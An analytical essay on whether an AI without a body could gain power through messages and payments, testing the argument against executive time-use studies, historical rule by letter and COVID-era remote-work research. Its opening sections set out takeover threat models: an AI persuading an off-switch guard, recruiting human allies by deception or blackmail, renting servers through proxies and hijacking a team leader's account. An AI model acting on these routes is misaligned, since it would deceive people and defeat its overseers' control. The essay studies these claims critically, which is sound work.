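# Power through command and communication: can an AI without a body hold it?

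## What is the claim that power works through words and money rather than bodies?

The chief executive of a shipping company makes decisions, gives instructions and authorises payments, and other people load the containers. A head of government likewise relies on other people to collect taxes. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that if great power is exercised mostly through words and money, a computer program able to send both could also hold great power. Critics reply that people follow a minister's or an executive's instructions only because of things a program lacks, such as an office that others recognise or police who will enforce a decision.

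The dispute arose because people who warn that AI systems might one day act against human interests are often told that software on a server cannot do anything to anyone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the long-term effects of AI, lists the lack of a body among the most common objections he hears.

### The terms

A digital-only AI can act only by sending and receiving data, such as messages, documents, payments and code. For example, it could answer a firm's email, rent server space and pay invoices, but it could not carry a box across the room. Robots are a borderline case because a program could steer one over a network. But an AI with a fleet of robots has a body of sorts, so the claim about words and money is interesting only if the AI can gain considerable power without robots.

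Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, including through other people and against resistance. A transport minister exercises it by having a motorway built through a valley despite the residents' opposition.

A command is an instruction that someone gives expecting others to follow it because of who gave it. A ship's captain who tells the helmsman to turn to port is giving a command, while a passenger who shouts the same words is making a suggestion. The captain has authority, a position whose holder's commands other people treat as reasons to act, whatever the commands contain. A court clerk who moves a hearing to Thursday because the judge said so would have moved it to Friday just as readily. Legitimacy is the belief, among those who receive commands, that the commander has a right to give them. Someone can hold a position of authority without it. After a coup, a colonel may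 occupy the president's office while half the civil service believes he has no right to be there.

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off. It doesn't require anyone to hold an office or believe in anyone's rights, so a blackmailer with stolen photographs can do it.

Strategic leverage is the ability to change what states or large organisations do despite their efforts to prevent it. Criminals who lock a dentist's files and collect a ransom have coerced the dentist, but to have strategic leverage they would need to do something like force a government to drop its sanctions policy while its security services were hunting them. The serious worry about AI is that it could gain strategic leverage, but many of the examples people offer are closer to the ransom case.

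### The argument in four premises

Few writers set the argument out formally, but it needs something like these steps:

1. People exercise most large-scale power through words, documents and payments.
2. Anyone with a network connection can send words, documents and payments.
3. These work the same whoever sends them.
4. An AI could use them well enough to prevail over people who oppose it.

If all four premises are true, a digital-only AI could have large-scale power. Premises 1 and 2 are close to everyday experience, though both have exceptions. Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on premises 3 and 4.

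Premise 3 is plausible for a bank transfer and much less so for an order to an army. It is also ambiguous. An AI's email might work because the recipient thinks a human sent it, or it might work even though the recipient knows a machine wrote it. An AI that relies on passing as human has to keep up the disguise through every phone call, audit and request for a meeting, and it loses whatever it gained that way when somebody finds out. An AI that people follow knowingly doesn't have this problem, but the argument then needs an explanation of why people follow it.

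Premise 4 concerns opposition. A trick that works on an unsuspecting person may fail once a bank freezes accounts, the police arrest accomplices or an engineer cuts the power. If premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, the AI is in the position of a competent stranger with a laptop. Many such people already exist, and almost none of them holds great power.

### The case for

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize in Physics, argues that an AI could exercise power by persuading people to act for it. At a conference in May 2023, he said that AI systems unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He added that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there. In a One Decision podcast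 interview, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he gave the example of Donald Trump, who he said had invaded the Capitol just by talking to people. Hinton made the same argument against the proposal to keep a big off switch, saying that an AI much more intelligent than its keepers would warn whoever guarded the switch that terrible things would follow if they used it. He judged at the time that AI systems were already about as persuasive as a person.

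The Capitol example is weaker than it sounds. It shows that a speaker can get other people to go where he does not go himself, but it gives no reason to think that an unknown sender could have done so. Trump was the sitting president, many in the crowd had trusted him for years, and he addressed them in person at a rally near the White House before people marched. The crowd also failed to stop Congress, which finished certifying the election within a day.

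The blogger Scott Alexander had made a more ambitious argument in 2016. He wrote that lions would tear apart a lone human who had no materials for making tools, but an AI would arrive in the middle of human civilisation, with people and machines to manipulate. He used two men as lower bounds on what it might do. Adolf Hitler took over much of a continent through oratory and a feel for his audience's prejudices, so a superhumanly skilled persuader should be able to do at least as much harm. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, became a multibillionaire by posting a design to a cryptography forum and keeping a store of the coins, so a superhumanly skilled programmer should be able to make at least as much money.

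A lower bound of this kind holds only if the AI has everything the man had and skill made the difference. Hitler had a party, a physical presence and a country in crisis, and many gifted speakers in other circumstances failed to gain power. Nakamoto is a much better example, because he worked entirely through digital channels and Bitcoin's users did not need to know who had designed it. But he, too, is one success picked in hindsight from many people with ideas on forums. His fortune also came from people who wanted what he had made, and nobody as powerful as a state was trying to stop him.

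Karnofsky's argument does without superhuman skill. He assumes an AI that has no body but can do anything that a human working remotely from a computer could do, and gets his effect from numbers. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing it would take to train an AI with transformative effects and how much to run one. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation by a computer. If training takes $10^{30}$ FLOP and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, then the computing power that produced the AI could afterwards run it for

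$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years.}$$

Over a single year, that is about 300 million copies working. Karnofsky estimates that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He considers it a starting point, since the copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

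Karnofsky chose inputs to fit an early arrival of around 2036, and his estimate of the number of copies changes in proportion to them. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central figure for running, but leaving training unchanged, reduces the number of copies to about 30 million. He notes that using her central assumptions throughout would instead raise the number above his. Either way the workforce is large, and the exact count matters less than the comparison he draws with humans. He argues that anyone who would worry about a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet, should also worry about the AIs.

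The picture supports premise 4 well because it replaces a lone genius with something the size of a country. It helps less with premise 3. A remote worker is a person with a name, a bank account and an employer who can sue, and the phrase "anything a remote worker could do" tacitly assumes all of that. Karnofsky addresses this difficulty, partly in his notes. He points out that customers can usually rent server time without appearing in person, and that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and wire the funds if the other side were willing to deal with it. Where that fails, human allies could hold the property and sign for it. The AIs might recruit them by deception, blackmail or an honest promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. A building full of servers would then officially belong to a human, and the authorities might have trouble noticing anything odd about it.

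Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI can act beyond its owner's servers as long as it can reach users or the wider Internet, because it can pay people for help, blackmail them, trick them or just ask. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and cite the users who campaigned to bring back a chatbot and the people who turned up to events that AI systems had announced. In their view, people believe software is stuck in a box because they fail to imagine being in its position and looking for a way out.

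In both accounts, words and money come early and physical means come later. Karnofsky's AIs use their allies and rented servers to acquire factories, robots and weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This claim is more modest than the claim that words and money give power by themselves, because it requires only that an AI could use them to acquire force before anyone cut it off. It is also harder to refute by pointing out that force still matters, since none of the three denies it.

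### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked this whole line of thought in an October 2016 talk in Zagreb, published on his site as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He observed that Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive, yet could not get his cat into a carrier if it did not want to go. Hawking could spend a whole career studying feline motivation and still fail to persuade it. Cegłowski anticipated the complaint that he was exploiting Hawking's disability, and answered that the disability was the point, because an AI would start out on a server somewhere, without a body, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants." Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the example with approval this June.

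Cegłowski uses the cat to make two points. The first is that intelligence without muscle cannot move an unwilling creature. The second is that a mind far more intelligent than ours probably could not think like a human, just as we cannot think like a cat. He then imagines Einstein, a burly man, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Einstein would have had to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might have done rather well. Australian soldiers who went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s also lost, despite being organised.

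The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of advanced AI, replied the following January in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response rejects the idea that a robot could fight its captors and run away but software in a server farm could not escape, because "in the modern economy, an internet connection is enough." Nobody needs a body to trade stocks, email subordinates, hire freelancers or permanent staff, make a telephone call or rent computers in the cloud. An AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could find someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, "like anyone else". People also collaborate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so they are easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail over a text channel, without any physical threat.

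MIRI has the stronger argument on this narrow point. Hawking's cat stays out of the carrier because cats have no language and no use for money, and making Hawking more intelligent would not change that. Humans have both language and a use for money. Cegłowski's own talk includes an example of words influencing a person. He recalls driving home through the Vermont woods listening to a late-night radio show for conspiracy theorists, and arriving convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

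The traits that make people reachable by message also let them defend themselves. Unlike a cat, a person can ask who is offering a treat and warn others. Cegłowski draws one defence from his nights with the radio, with help from an essay by Alexander. A person who notices that he finds every clever story convincing, including stories that contradict one another, can stop acting on clever stories. A guard at Hinton's off switch could adopt that rule before the conversation started. The phrase "like anyone else" also restates premise 3. MIRI's examples of hiring and renting show that strangers can complete many transactions without meeting. Emailing subordinates is different, because the sender must already have subordinates.

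MIRI argues that repeated encounters in a contest between humans and an AI would favour the more adaptive side. Humans, for example, once fought rats with clubs and cats and now use traps, poison and birth control. To the objection that a lone genius cannot do much, the reply is that a rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins who share what they learn. Karnofsky made the same point about copies some years later. The rats are an awkward precedent for a digital-only AI, because someone had to set the traps by hand.

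### Five channels

MIRI's phrase "persuade (or hire, blackmail, etc.)" groups methods that work for quite different reasons. An AI could get people to act through at least five channels, and the sender's identity matters to a different degree in each.

| Channel | Why the other person acts | Example | Does it matter who sends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The sender holds a position that the recipient answers to | A hospital director orders a ward to close | Almost entirely |
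| Payment | The recipient wants the money | A stranger books a courier online | Little, if the money clears and no rule forbids the deal |
| Persuasion | The recipient comes to believe or want something new | A pamphlet changes a vote | Less for an argument that readers can check, more for one they must take on trust |
| Threat | The recipient fears what the sender will do | A blackmailer holds stolen emails | Only as far as it bears on whether the sender can and will carry out the threat |
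| Advice that others come to depend on | The recipient has stopped checking, or no longer can | A supermarket orders what its forecasting software recommends | Yes, and a reputation as good software helps |

Yudkowsky and Soares list tricking people alongside paying and blackmailing them, but trickery can be part of any of the five. For example, a forged email from a company's finance director is a command that falsely claims the director's authority, and a bluff is a threat that the person making it can't or won't carry out.

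Once the channels are separated, the examples support different claims. Hinton's remarks and the case of Hitler's oratory concern persuasion, aided by a known speaker's standing. Nakamoto's fortune concerns money. The freelancer with the cat carrier is an example of payment, which doesn't show that an AI could give orders to a regiment. A defender of the wider claim can answer that one channel can lead to another, as when an AI uses money to hire a human ally, who then obtains a post with the right to command. Karnofsky's scenarios have this form. But at each step somebody may ask questions or change sides, and the ally who obtains the post may decide that he no longer needs the AI.

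The two sides spend the least time on advice, although it requires the least of an AI. Karnofsky touches on it when he expects companies to use AI systems in high-level decisions. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A manager who approves whatever the software recommends keeps formal authority but has handed over much of the real authority. This can happen without anyone obeying a machine or being deceived about who is giving the advice. How much power the AI gains depends on whether the manager could still refuse, and on how soon someone would notice if the recommendations began to serve another purpose.

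## How much of a leader's work is talking, writing and paying?

Premise 1, that people exercise most large-scale power through words, documents and payments, is partly a claim about how powerful people spend their days. Researchers have tested that part by recording how chief executives spend their working hours.

### The executives' diaries

In *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970), Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, describes watching five American chief executives for a week each. They ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a consumer goods manufacturer, a school system and a technology company. Earlier researchers had asked managers to tick boxes in a diary. Mintzberg objected that such a form can record only the activities its designer expects, so he noted every meeting, call and letter himself and developed the categories as he went. The results became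 widely known through his 1973 book *The Nature of Managerial Work*.

Mintzberg's subjects worked a total of 202 hours, and nearly all of it was communication of some kind. About half of their activities took less than nine minutes. They sent 231 pieces of mail, 25 on their own initiative and the rest in reaction to something they had received. To show how he coded the data, Mintzberg describes the morning of a composite manager, Mr. M., who signs a request for federal research funds without reading it. Later that morning, the executive vice-president calls from Los Angeles, where the other side in a negotiation wants thirteen million. Mr. M. tells him to offer no more than ten but to be prepared to settle for twelve.

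A leader can approve large payments in a few minutes, with a signature or a nod in a meeting. This is presumably why none of the main time-use studies counts paying as a separate activity. We can therefore learn little from them about how much of a leader's power depends on money.

Five people is a small sample, but later studies agree with it fairly well. *Note—Mintzberg was Right!* reports that a repeat of the study with four top managers supported the original "in all important dimensions". Oshagbemi (1995), in *Management development and managers' use of their time*, compared 21 sets of figures from diary and observation studies of people ranging from managing directors to police chiefs and school principals. Meetings took between 32% and 73% of their working time, typically about half, and the telephone took at most 11%.

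Two larger studies followed. In *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Porter and Nohria tracked 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each. The executives' assistants coded their time in 15-minute blocks around the clock and regularly checked the coding with them. This produced nearly 60,000 hours of data. The companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. All 27 executives had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives of large companies, so they were not a random sample.

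Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, gave up some of that detail for a much bigger sample of 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their analysts telephoned each executive or a personal assistant every morning for a week to ask what the executive planned to do that day, and every evening to ask what the executive had done. They recorded only activities that lasted more than 15 minutes.

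| Study | Meetings | In person | At a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintzberg | 69% of working time | 72%, counting walks around the premises | 6% on the telephone; mail is part of the 22% spent at a desk |
| Porter and Nohria | 72% | 61% | 24% electronic; 15% telephone and written correspondence |
| Bandiera and colleagues | From just over 40% (bottom quarter of executives) to 65% (top quarter) | Most of the 70% spent interacting with others | About 7% of the interactive time they analysed |

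The categories don't match exactly. Porter and Nohria's executives spent 72% of their time in meetings but only 61% face to face, so at least 11% went to meetings by telephone or screen. Bandiera and colleagues probably undercount email, because few people spend more than 15 minutes on a message.

Even so, all three studies find that executives work mostly by talking, and that they do much of that talking in person. This matters for the step from premise 1 to premise 2, because a network connection does not let anyone talk in person. Porter and Nohria argue that executives learn what is really going on by meeting people, and that employees watch closely whom the chief executive makes time for. In their view, the job is at its core "a face-to-face one".

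Diaries record what executives chose to do, however, and an executive who flew to a meeting might have managed just as well by video. The COVID-19 pandemic later forced many managers to try this. Even before then, Bandiera and colleagues' data hinted that presence on the factory floor is not what counts. Their algorithm identified two patterns of behaviour in the executives' activities and scored each executive by how closely they followed one or the other. "Managers" visited plants and met people one at a time, often production staff or suppliers. "Leaders" brought together senior executives and people from several departments. The leader pattern contained about twice as much telephone, video and email contact as the manager pattern and about a ninth as many plant visits. Firms whose executives were closer to the leader pattern did better on average.

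### Government by paper

Rulers governed from a distance long before telephones. A Roman emperor could not visit most of the towns he ruled, and the historian Fergus Millar argued in *The Emperor in the Roman World* (1977) that much of an emperor's work consisted of answering the letters, embassies and petitions that came to him. Like Mintzberg's executives, he mostly reacted. When an ordinary person sent a petition, the emperor's office wrote a short answer beneath the request, and the petitioner was largely responsible for getting a copy and showing it to the governor or judge who could act on it.

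In 238 the villagers of Skaptopara, in what is now Bulgaria, petitioned the emperor Gordian III. They lived near hot springs and a busy market, and visiting soldiers and officials kept demanding free food and lodging. Provincial governors had already ordered these visitors to leave the village alone, but the orders had worked only for a while. Gordian told the villagers to take the matter to the governor. They carved the exchange in stone, which suggests they thought the emperor's attention was worth advertising. But his reply could protect them only if a governor took up the case and the soldiers on the road obeyed him.

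Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, is the standard example of a king who ruled from a desk. His councils sent him written summaries of the questions before them, and he wrote his decisions in the margins. His letters to the viceroys in Mexico and Peru took months to arrive. There he relied on officials who owed their posts to the Crown and expected a judicial inquiry into their conduct when they left office.

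Those officials also had a recognised way of not carrying out the king's orders. A governor who thought an order unjust or based on bad information could declare "I obey but do not comply", which acknowledged the king's legitimacy but suspended the order until he had reconsidered it. The king's soldiers in the Low Countries needed pay as well as written orders. In 1576, after the Crown had stopped payments to its bankers, unpaid troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp.

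American companies built something similar in the nineteenth century. JoAnne Yates, a historian of business communication, traces the change in *Control through Communication* (1989). The owner of a small firm could give most of his instructions by word of mouth, and wrote letters mainly to outsiders. Railroads outgrew this method early, because their employees worked along hundreds of miles of track and a misunderstanding could kill people. After two trains collided on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts in 1841, the company put in writing who was responsible for what. In the following decades, firms adopted the typewriter, carbon paper and the vertical file. They dropped the courtesies from internal letters, which became memos, and added subject lines so that clerks knew where to file them. Managers could now look up their past orders and compare one month's reports with the next.

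The telegraph let a dispatcher direct trains he could not see. An operator at the station wrote down the dispatcher's order, repeated it back to him and handed it to the crew. The dispatcher's command therefore also depended on trained operators the railroad could trust and crews who knew the rule book. The crews had good reasons to comply, since the company could dismiss them and disobeying an order could cause a collision with an oncoming train.

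The emperor, the king and the dispatcher all commanded people they never met, so a leader does not always have to be physically present where orders are received. But those people already held posts and knew whose orders they were supposed to follow.

### From hours to causes

The share of time a leader spends talking and writing does not measure how much those activities contribute to an outcome, although the diaries are sometimes taken to show that words do most of an organisation's work. A surgeon may spend most of the week in consultations, but the patients still need their operations. Mintzberg quotes an early critic, David Marples, who complained that studies of how managers spend their time measure only inputs, when a manager's main output is the resolution of issues. Mintzberg did not claim that hours measure effects, but he replied that the objection did not invalidate the approach,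 and that an observer who also notes the purpose of each contact can learn something about output.

Time spent on the same kind of activity can also produce different results. The London School of Economics' *The CEO Time Use Project* describes an earlier study of 94 Italian chief executives, who spent about 85% of their time working with other people. Time with people inside the company was associated with higher productivity, while time with outsiders had no measurable effect on performance.

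The best evidence that a leader's communication has effects comes from Bandiera and colleagues. Holding labour, capital and other standard firm characteristics fixed, they found that firms whose executive scored one standard deviation closer to the leader pattern had 7% higher sales. A firm's performance before an appointment did not predict how the new executive would behave, and the gains appeared gradually, about three years after the appointment. Both findings count against the explanation that successful firms attract such executives. The researchers also conclude that some firms do better with a manager, so the benefit comes from matching the executive to the firm. They can't rule out that some other trait, such as charisma, makes the leader pattern work.

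The 7% figure compares two ways of running a firm that already has workers and machines. It doesn't say what fraction of sales comes from the executive's words, and there may be no such fraction. Suppose that an army's output is the smaller of two quantities:

$$Y = \min(O, H)$$

Output is $\min(O, H)$, where $H$ is the number of soldiers and $O$ is the number of soldiers for whom there are orders they will follow. With 10,000 of each, output is 10,000. Without orders it is $\min(0, 10{,}000) = 0$, and without soldiers it is $\min(10{,}000, 0) = 0$. If each input got credit for the output lost without it, the credits would add up to 200%, so neither input accounts for "most" of the power. The time the general spent on the orders, whether ten minutes or ten hours, doesn't change this.

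Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide the credit for joint work. It credits each contributor with the average amount that output would rise when he joined, if the contributors joined one at a time in random order. Suppose there are one general and 10,000 soldiers, and each soldier produces one unit if the general is there and nothing otherwise. On average, half the soldiers join before the general, so he gets credit for 5,000 units. Each soldier gets credit for half a unit. The general's share is therefore half of the total, but 10,000 times any one soldier's share.

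This comes closer to what people mean when they say that a general is powerful. One man supplies all the orders, while thousands of people supply the physical work, although the orders are no bigger a cause than the work. His share also depends on nobody being able to replace him. If the soldiers would follow either of two generals equally well, the same calculation gives each general only about 1,667 units, and the soldiers' combined share rises to two thirds. A newcomer whose orders no soldier would follow gets nothing, however good the orders are, and an AI with a network connection but no authority is in the same position.

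Real armies don't fit the formula exactly, because soldiers without orders can still defend themselves or loot a town, while a general without soldiers can do very little of either. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that words matter more.

A weaker version of premise 1 holds. People at the top of a working organisation can do nearly all of their own part of the job by communicating and authorising payments, and their part can be indispensable. This answers the objection that software could never hold power because it has no hands, since a chief executive's job involves little manual work beyond signing things. But it applies to people whose orders others already follow, and it doesn't explain how a sender without that standing could acquire it.

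## What did remote management during COVID-19 show?

In March 2020, many managers had to find out whether they could do their jobs without meeting anyone in person. Governments closed offices, and within weeks companies that had never planned to run on email and video calls were doing so.

Premise 2, that anyone with a network connection can send words, documents and payments, is hardly in doubt if taken literally. It is less obvious that an organisation keeps working when its managers can do only those things. The pandemic is the largest test of that so far.

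### Who went home

Early in the pandemic, the economists Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified every occupation by whether people could do it entirely at home, and combined the result with employment counts. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, they found that 37% of American jobs qualified. These jobs tended to pay better, so they accounted for 46% of wages. In poorer countries, a smaller share of jobs could be done at home. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, the pair regard 37% as an upper bound.

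In May 2020, 35% of employed Americans teleworked because of the pandemic, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Highlights of May 2020 to September 2022 supplemental data*. The share fell to 31% in June and 26% in July. The May figure is close to Dingel and Neiman's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because it measures something else. It includes anyone who had worked from home because of the pandemic at any point in the previous four weeks, and leaves out people who already worked entirely from home before the pandemic. It also covers only people who had jobs, and by May many waiters and shop assistants had lost theirs, which pushed the share up.

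Telework varied widely by occupation. In June, 54% of professionals teleworked, compared with 7% of service workers and 5% of people in production and transport. The Bureau groups managers with business and finance staff, and only half of that group teleworked. Many of the rest presumably ran a shop, a ward or a building site and worked there with their staff.

### Office work by screen

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied how more than 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States communicated before and after the company sent its office staff home in March 2020. According to *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021), 18% of the employees were already working remotely, so changes in how they communicated could not be due to leaving the office. The researchers subtracted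 those changes from the changes among similar colleagues who had just gone home, and took the remainder as the effect of remote work. A simple before-and-after comparison would also have included the effects of closed schools and general anxiety.

Employees kept up with the people they already worked closely with and had less contact with everyone else. The share of collaboration time they spent with people in other groups fell by about a quarter. They added new collaborators more slowly and dropped fewer old ones. They sent more email and instant messages, while remote work cut their total time in meetings and calls by 5%. The researchers suspect that the shift to written messages made complex information harder to convey. They could not check this directly because they had only counts of messages and hours, not the content of the messages or a measure of how much work got done. The data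 end in June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, so any slower effects would not appear in them.

In *Work from Home & Productivity*, Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022) measured the output of 10,384 employees of HCL Technologies, a large IT services company in India, from April 2019 to August 2020. Each employee had a monthly target, such as a number of pieces of code that met the client's standards, and software on company devices recorded how long the employee was actively working. After employees began working from home, average output fell by at most about half a percentage point of the target. Recorded working time rose from about five hours a day to seven, so output per hour fell by 8 to 19%, depending on the method of estimation.

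Employees without children also became less productive, so childcare doesn't explain the drop. The drop came as soon as people went home and did not follow the rise and fall of infections. Employees spent more time in large meetings and had fewer long uninterrupted stretches. One-to-one meetings with their manager went from about one every six weeks to one every nine.

Total output matters more here than output per hour. HCL's employees still met their targets almost in full, and the company's revenue and workforce each grew by more than 5% in 2020. The burden of running the company remotely fell mainly on employees, who worked longer days to reach targets set by a firm that already employed them.

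Working over video hurt some tasks more than others. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned pairs of people to work together either in the same room or over video. Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* describes two versions of the experiment. In the laboratory, 602 participants thought up creative uses for a product. In the field, nearly 1,500 engineers at a telecommunications company with sites in five countries thought up new products. Both times, the pairs on video did worse at producing ideas but were at least as good at choosing which idea to pursue. In the laboratory, they also spent more time looking at each other and less time looking around the room, which was associated with having fewer ideas. A leader who mostly picks between options that other people have prepared, as Philip II did in the margins of his councils' papers, may therefore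 lose little by working at a distance.

The best-designed study of the period tested part-time remote work. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, ran a six-month randomised trial with 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the rest came in all week. During the trial, 4.8% of the first group quit, compared with 7.2% of the second. The researchers found no effect on performance grades over the next two years, on promotions or on the amount of code that engineers wrote. Before the trial, the 395 managers taking part expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average. Afterwards, they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

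The trial is good evidence that employees don't need to be in the office every day. But they still spent three days a week there and had been with the company for 6.4 years on average, so the trial provides little evidence about managing by screen alone.

Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Work, Employee Mix, and Performance*, studied Tempo, a Turkish call-centre company that answers the telephone for banks, food chains and mobile operators. Tempo moved 3,500 agents home within two weeks in March 2020 and kept them there after the lockdowns ended. The researchers analysed the records of agents who handled calls for one mobile operator from 2019 to January 2023. Calls per hour rose by about 8% during the lockdown period and settled more than 9% above their old level, while customers' ratings improved. About 95% of the gain came from the same agents working faster, so better recruits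 don't explain it.

Tempo's work was unusually easy to manage remotely because a computer sent each call to the first free agent and the company could measure every call. HCL's engineers needed one another's help much more. According to HCAMag's *Is full-time WFH working out?*, Bloom says fully remote work runs smoothly for payroll, benefits and IT support. He, José María Barrero and Steven Davis reviewed studies from several countries and found that fully remote employees were 10 to 20% less productive, according to Center for Retirement Research's *Hybrid Work is Having More Success than Fully Remote*. Barrero told Fortune (2023) that supervising, training and mentoring fully remote employees is much harder than doing so with people who come in a few times a week.

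Some large employers have since ordered everyone back to the office. Fore (2026), in *Forget RTO*, reports that JPMorgan Chase has called its more than 300,000 employees in five days a week. The director of the US government's personnel office wrote this January that the government was not well equipped to supervise a massive, largely remote workforce. These orders don't necessarily mean that remote management failed, because employers can have other reasons for them. In a survey that Fore cites, one in five human resources professionals admitted that their company hoped its office policy would make people quit. The argument over returning to the office is also about whether remote work is somewhat better or somewhat worse. A company that loses a tenth of its productivity can still function, which is all premise 2 requires.

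### The work that did not move

All of these organisations relied on people who could not work from home. Tempo gave its agents laptops, which somebody had to make and deliver, and which needed electricity. In March 2020 Amazon announced that it would hire another 100,000 people for its American warehouses and delivery network. Nurses kept turning patients in intensive care. In France, police officers stopped people in the street to check the forms they needed to leave home, so even the order that kept office workers at home depended partly on officers on patrol.

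New York's grid operator had control-room staff live in isolation on site for weeks so that an outbreak could not leave the grid without people to run it. These staff work from secure rooms with dedicated equipment, even though their job sounds ideal for remote work because it consists largely of watching screens and giving instructions.

Hospitals still divide between jobs that must be done on site and jobs that can be done from home. Accounts staff can work remotely for good, as long as other staff are there to look after the patients. Fore describes a recent study of 7,704 employees at a cancer centre in Texas, of whom about half worked entirely on site and a quarter entirely remotely. The remote employees reported the highest well-being, and employees with higher well-being were less likely to leave within a year. But the researchers did not track productivity, and people who can work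 from home probably differ from ward staff in many other ways.

Dingel and Neiman attribute 46% of wages to jobs people can do at home, but this does not mean that 46% of output would survive if everyone else stopped working. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, they warn that the two kinds of job probably depend on each other. As with the general and his soldiers, a lockdown that stopped all physical work could reduce output to nothing, even if everyone who could work from home kept working.

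The real lockdowns were partial, but the employment figures show some of the effect. In May 2020, 49.8 million Americans told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they had been unable to work at some point in the last four weeks because their employer had closed or lost business. Most of those employers presumably still had telephones, email and access to a bank account, but a restaurant owner who could text every cook and waiter still had no work for them.

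### What the managers brought with them

The studies are informative about remote work because so little else changed. Tempo kept the same shifts, pay and team structure. HCL kept the same targets and still passed them down from the chief executive to each team's supervisor, who set goals for individual employees. Most employees took instructions from the same people as in February. They had met these people and expected to meet them again. Their contracts obliged them to follow reasonable instructions, and the company could promote or dismiss them. Messages arrived through accounts and devices that the company controlled, so employees had good reason to believe that a message from their boss was genuine.

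Some rules assumed that people would be in the same room, and somebody with authority had to change them before people could act remotely. For example, parliaments approved remote voting, and governments allowed witnesses to watch the signing of a will by video.

These conditions make the studies much less informative about premise 3, that words and payments work the same whoever sends them. The studies compared managers in the office with the same managers on a screen. Testing premise 3 would require two people to send the same instructions over the same channel, only one of whom held a recognised position. No company ran that experiment in 2020, and a company would be unlikely to agree to it.

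### People who had never met

Personal acquaintance is easier to separate from position, because companies kept hiring. At Tempo, new agents typically started about 12 weeks after they applied, so some winter applicants started just before the lockdown and had their first training in person, while others started just after it began and did everything remotely. Aksoy and colleagues found that the first group was more productive in the long run and considerably less likely to leave. The timing was close to accidental, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who chose one kind of training. But the company had only just improvised its remote training, so some of the gap may reflect a rushed start.

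The other evidence also supports this. Gibbs and colleagues found that output at HCL fell slightly among newer employees and stayed about the same among longer-serving ones. Microsoft's employees were slower to form new working relationships. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that new hires do better when they spend three days a week working alongside their colleagues, according to a second article in Fortune (2023).

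A randomised trial by the same five economists who studied Tempo suggests that even a little contact helps. King's College London's *Co-ordinated office time can boost productivity and communication between colleagues* (2026) reports that a large service company brought some of its fully remote customer-service teams into the office together on one fixed day a month for nine months, while the others stayed at home. After the trial, the teams that had come in handled 7.8% more calls per hour. Their attrition was 13.7%, compared with 21% among those who stayed at home. People randomly seated next to each other were more likely to talk to each other afterwards. The economists put the benefits at around five times the cost, including transport and meals.

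So meeting in person helps people work better and stay longer, but the agents whom Tempo trained remotely still answered calls. Only 240 of the 1,766 agents in the data were there before, during and after the pandemic, so by the end many were probably taking instructions from team leaders they had never met.

Some companies had been remote from the start. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, has no offices, though it had organised gatherings where employees met in person. It recruited engineers by video, gave them work in writing and paid them across borders. When it listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in October 2021, it had more than a thousand employees in dozens of countries.

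This supports the argument about AI more than the rest of the pandemic evidence does, because it removes one possible reason why a digital-only AI could not manage people. Subordinates don't need to have met their manager in person. An agent who has never seen her team leader still knows that Tempo exists, that it pays wages every month and that the team leader can report her for missing a shift. Her trust is mostly in the company, which has told her whose instructions to follow. An AI might inherit some of that trust if a company put it in the team leader's place. It might also do so by taking over the team leader's account, at least until somebody noticed.

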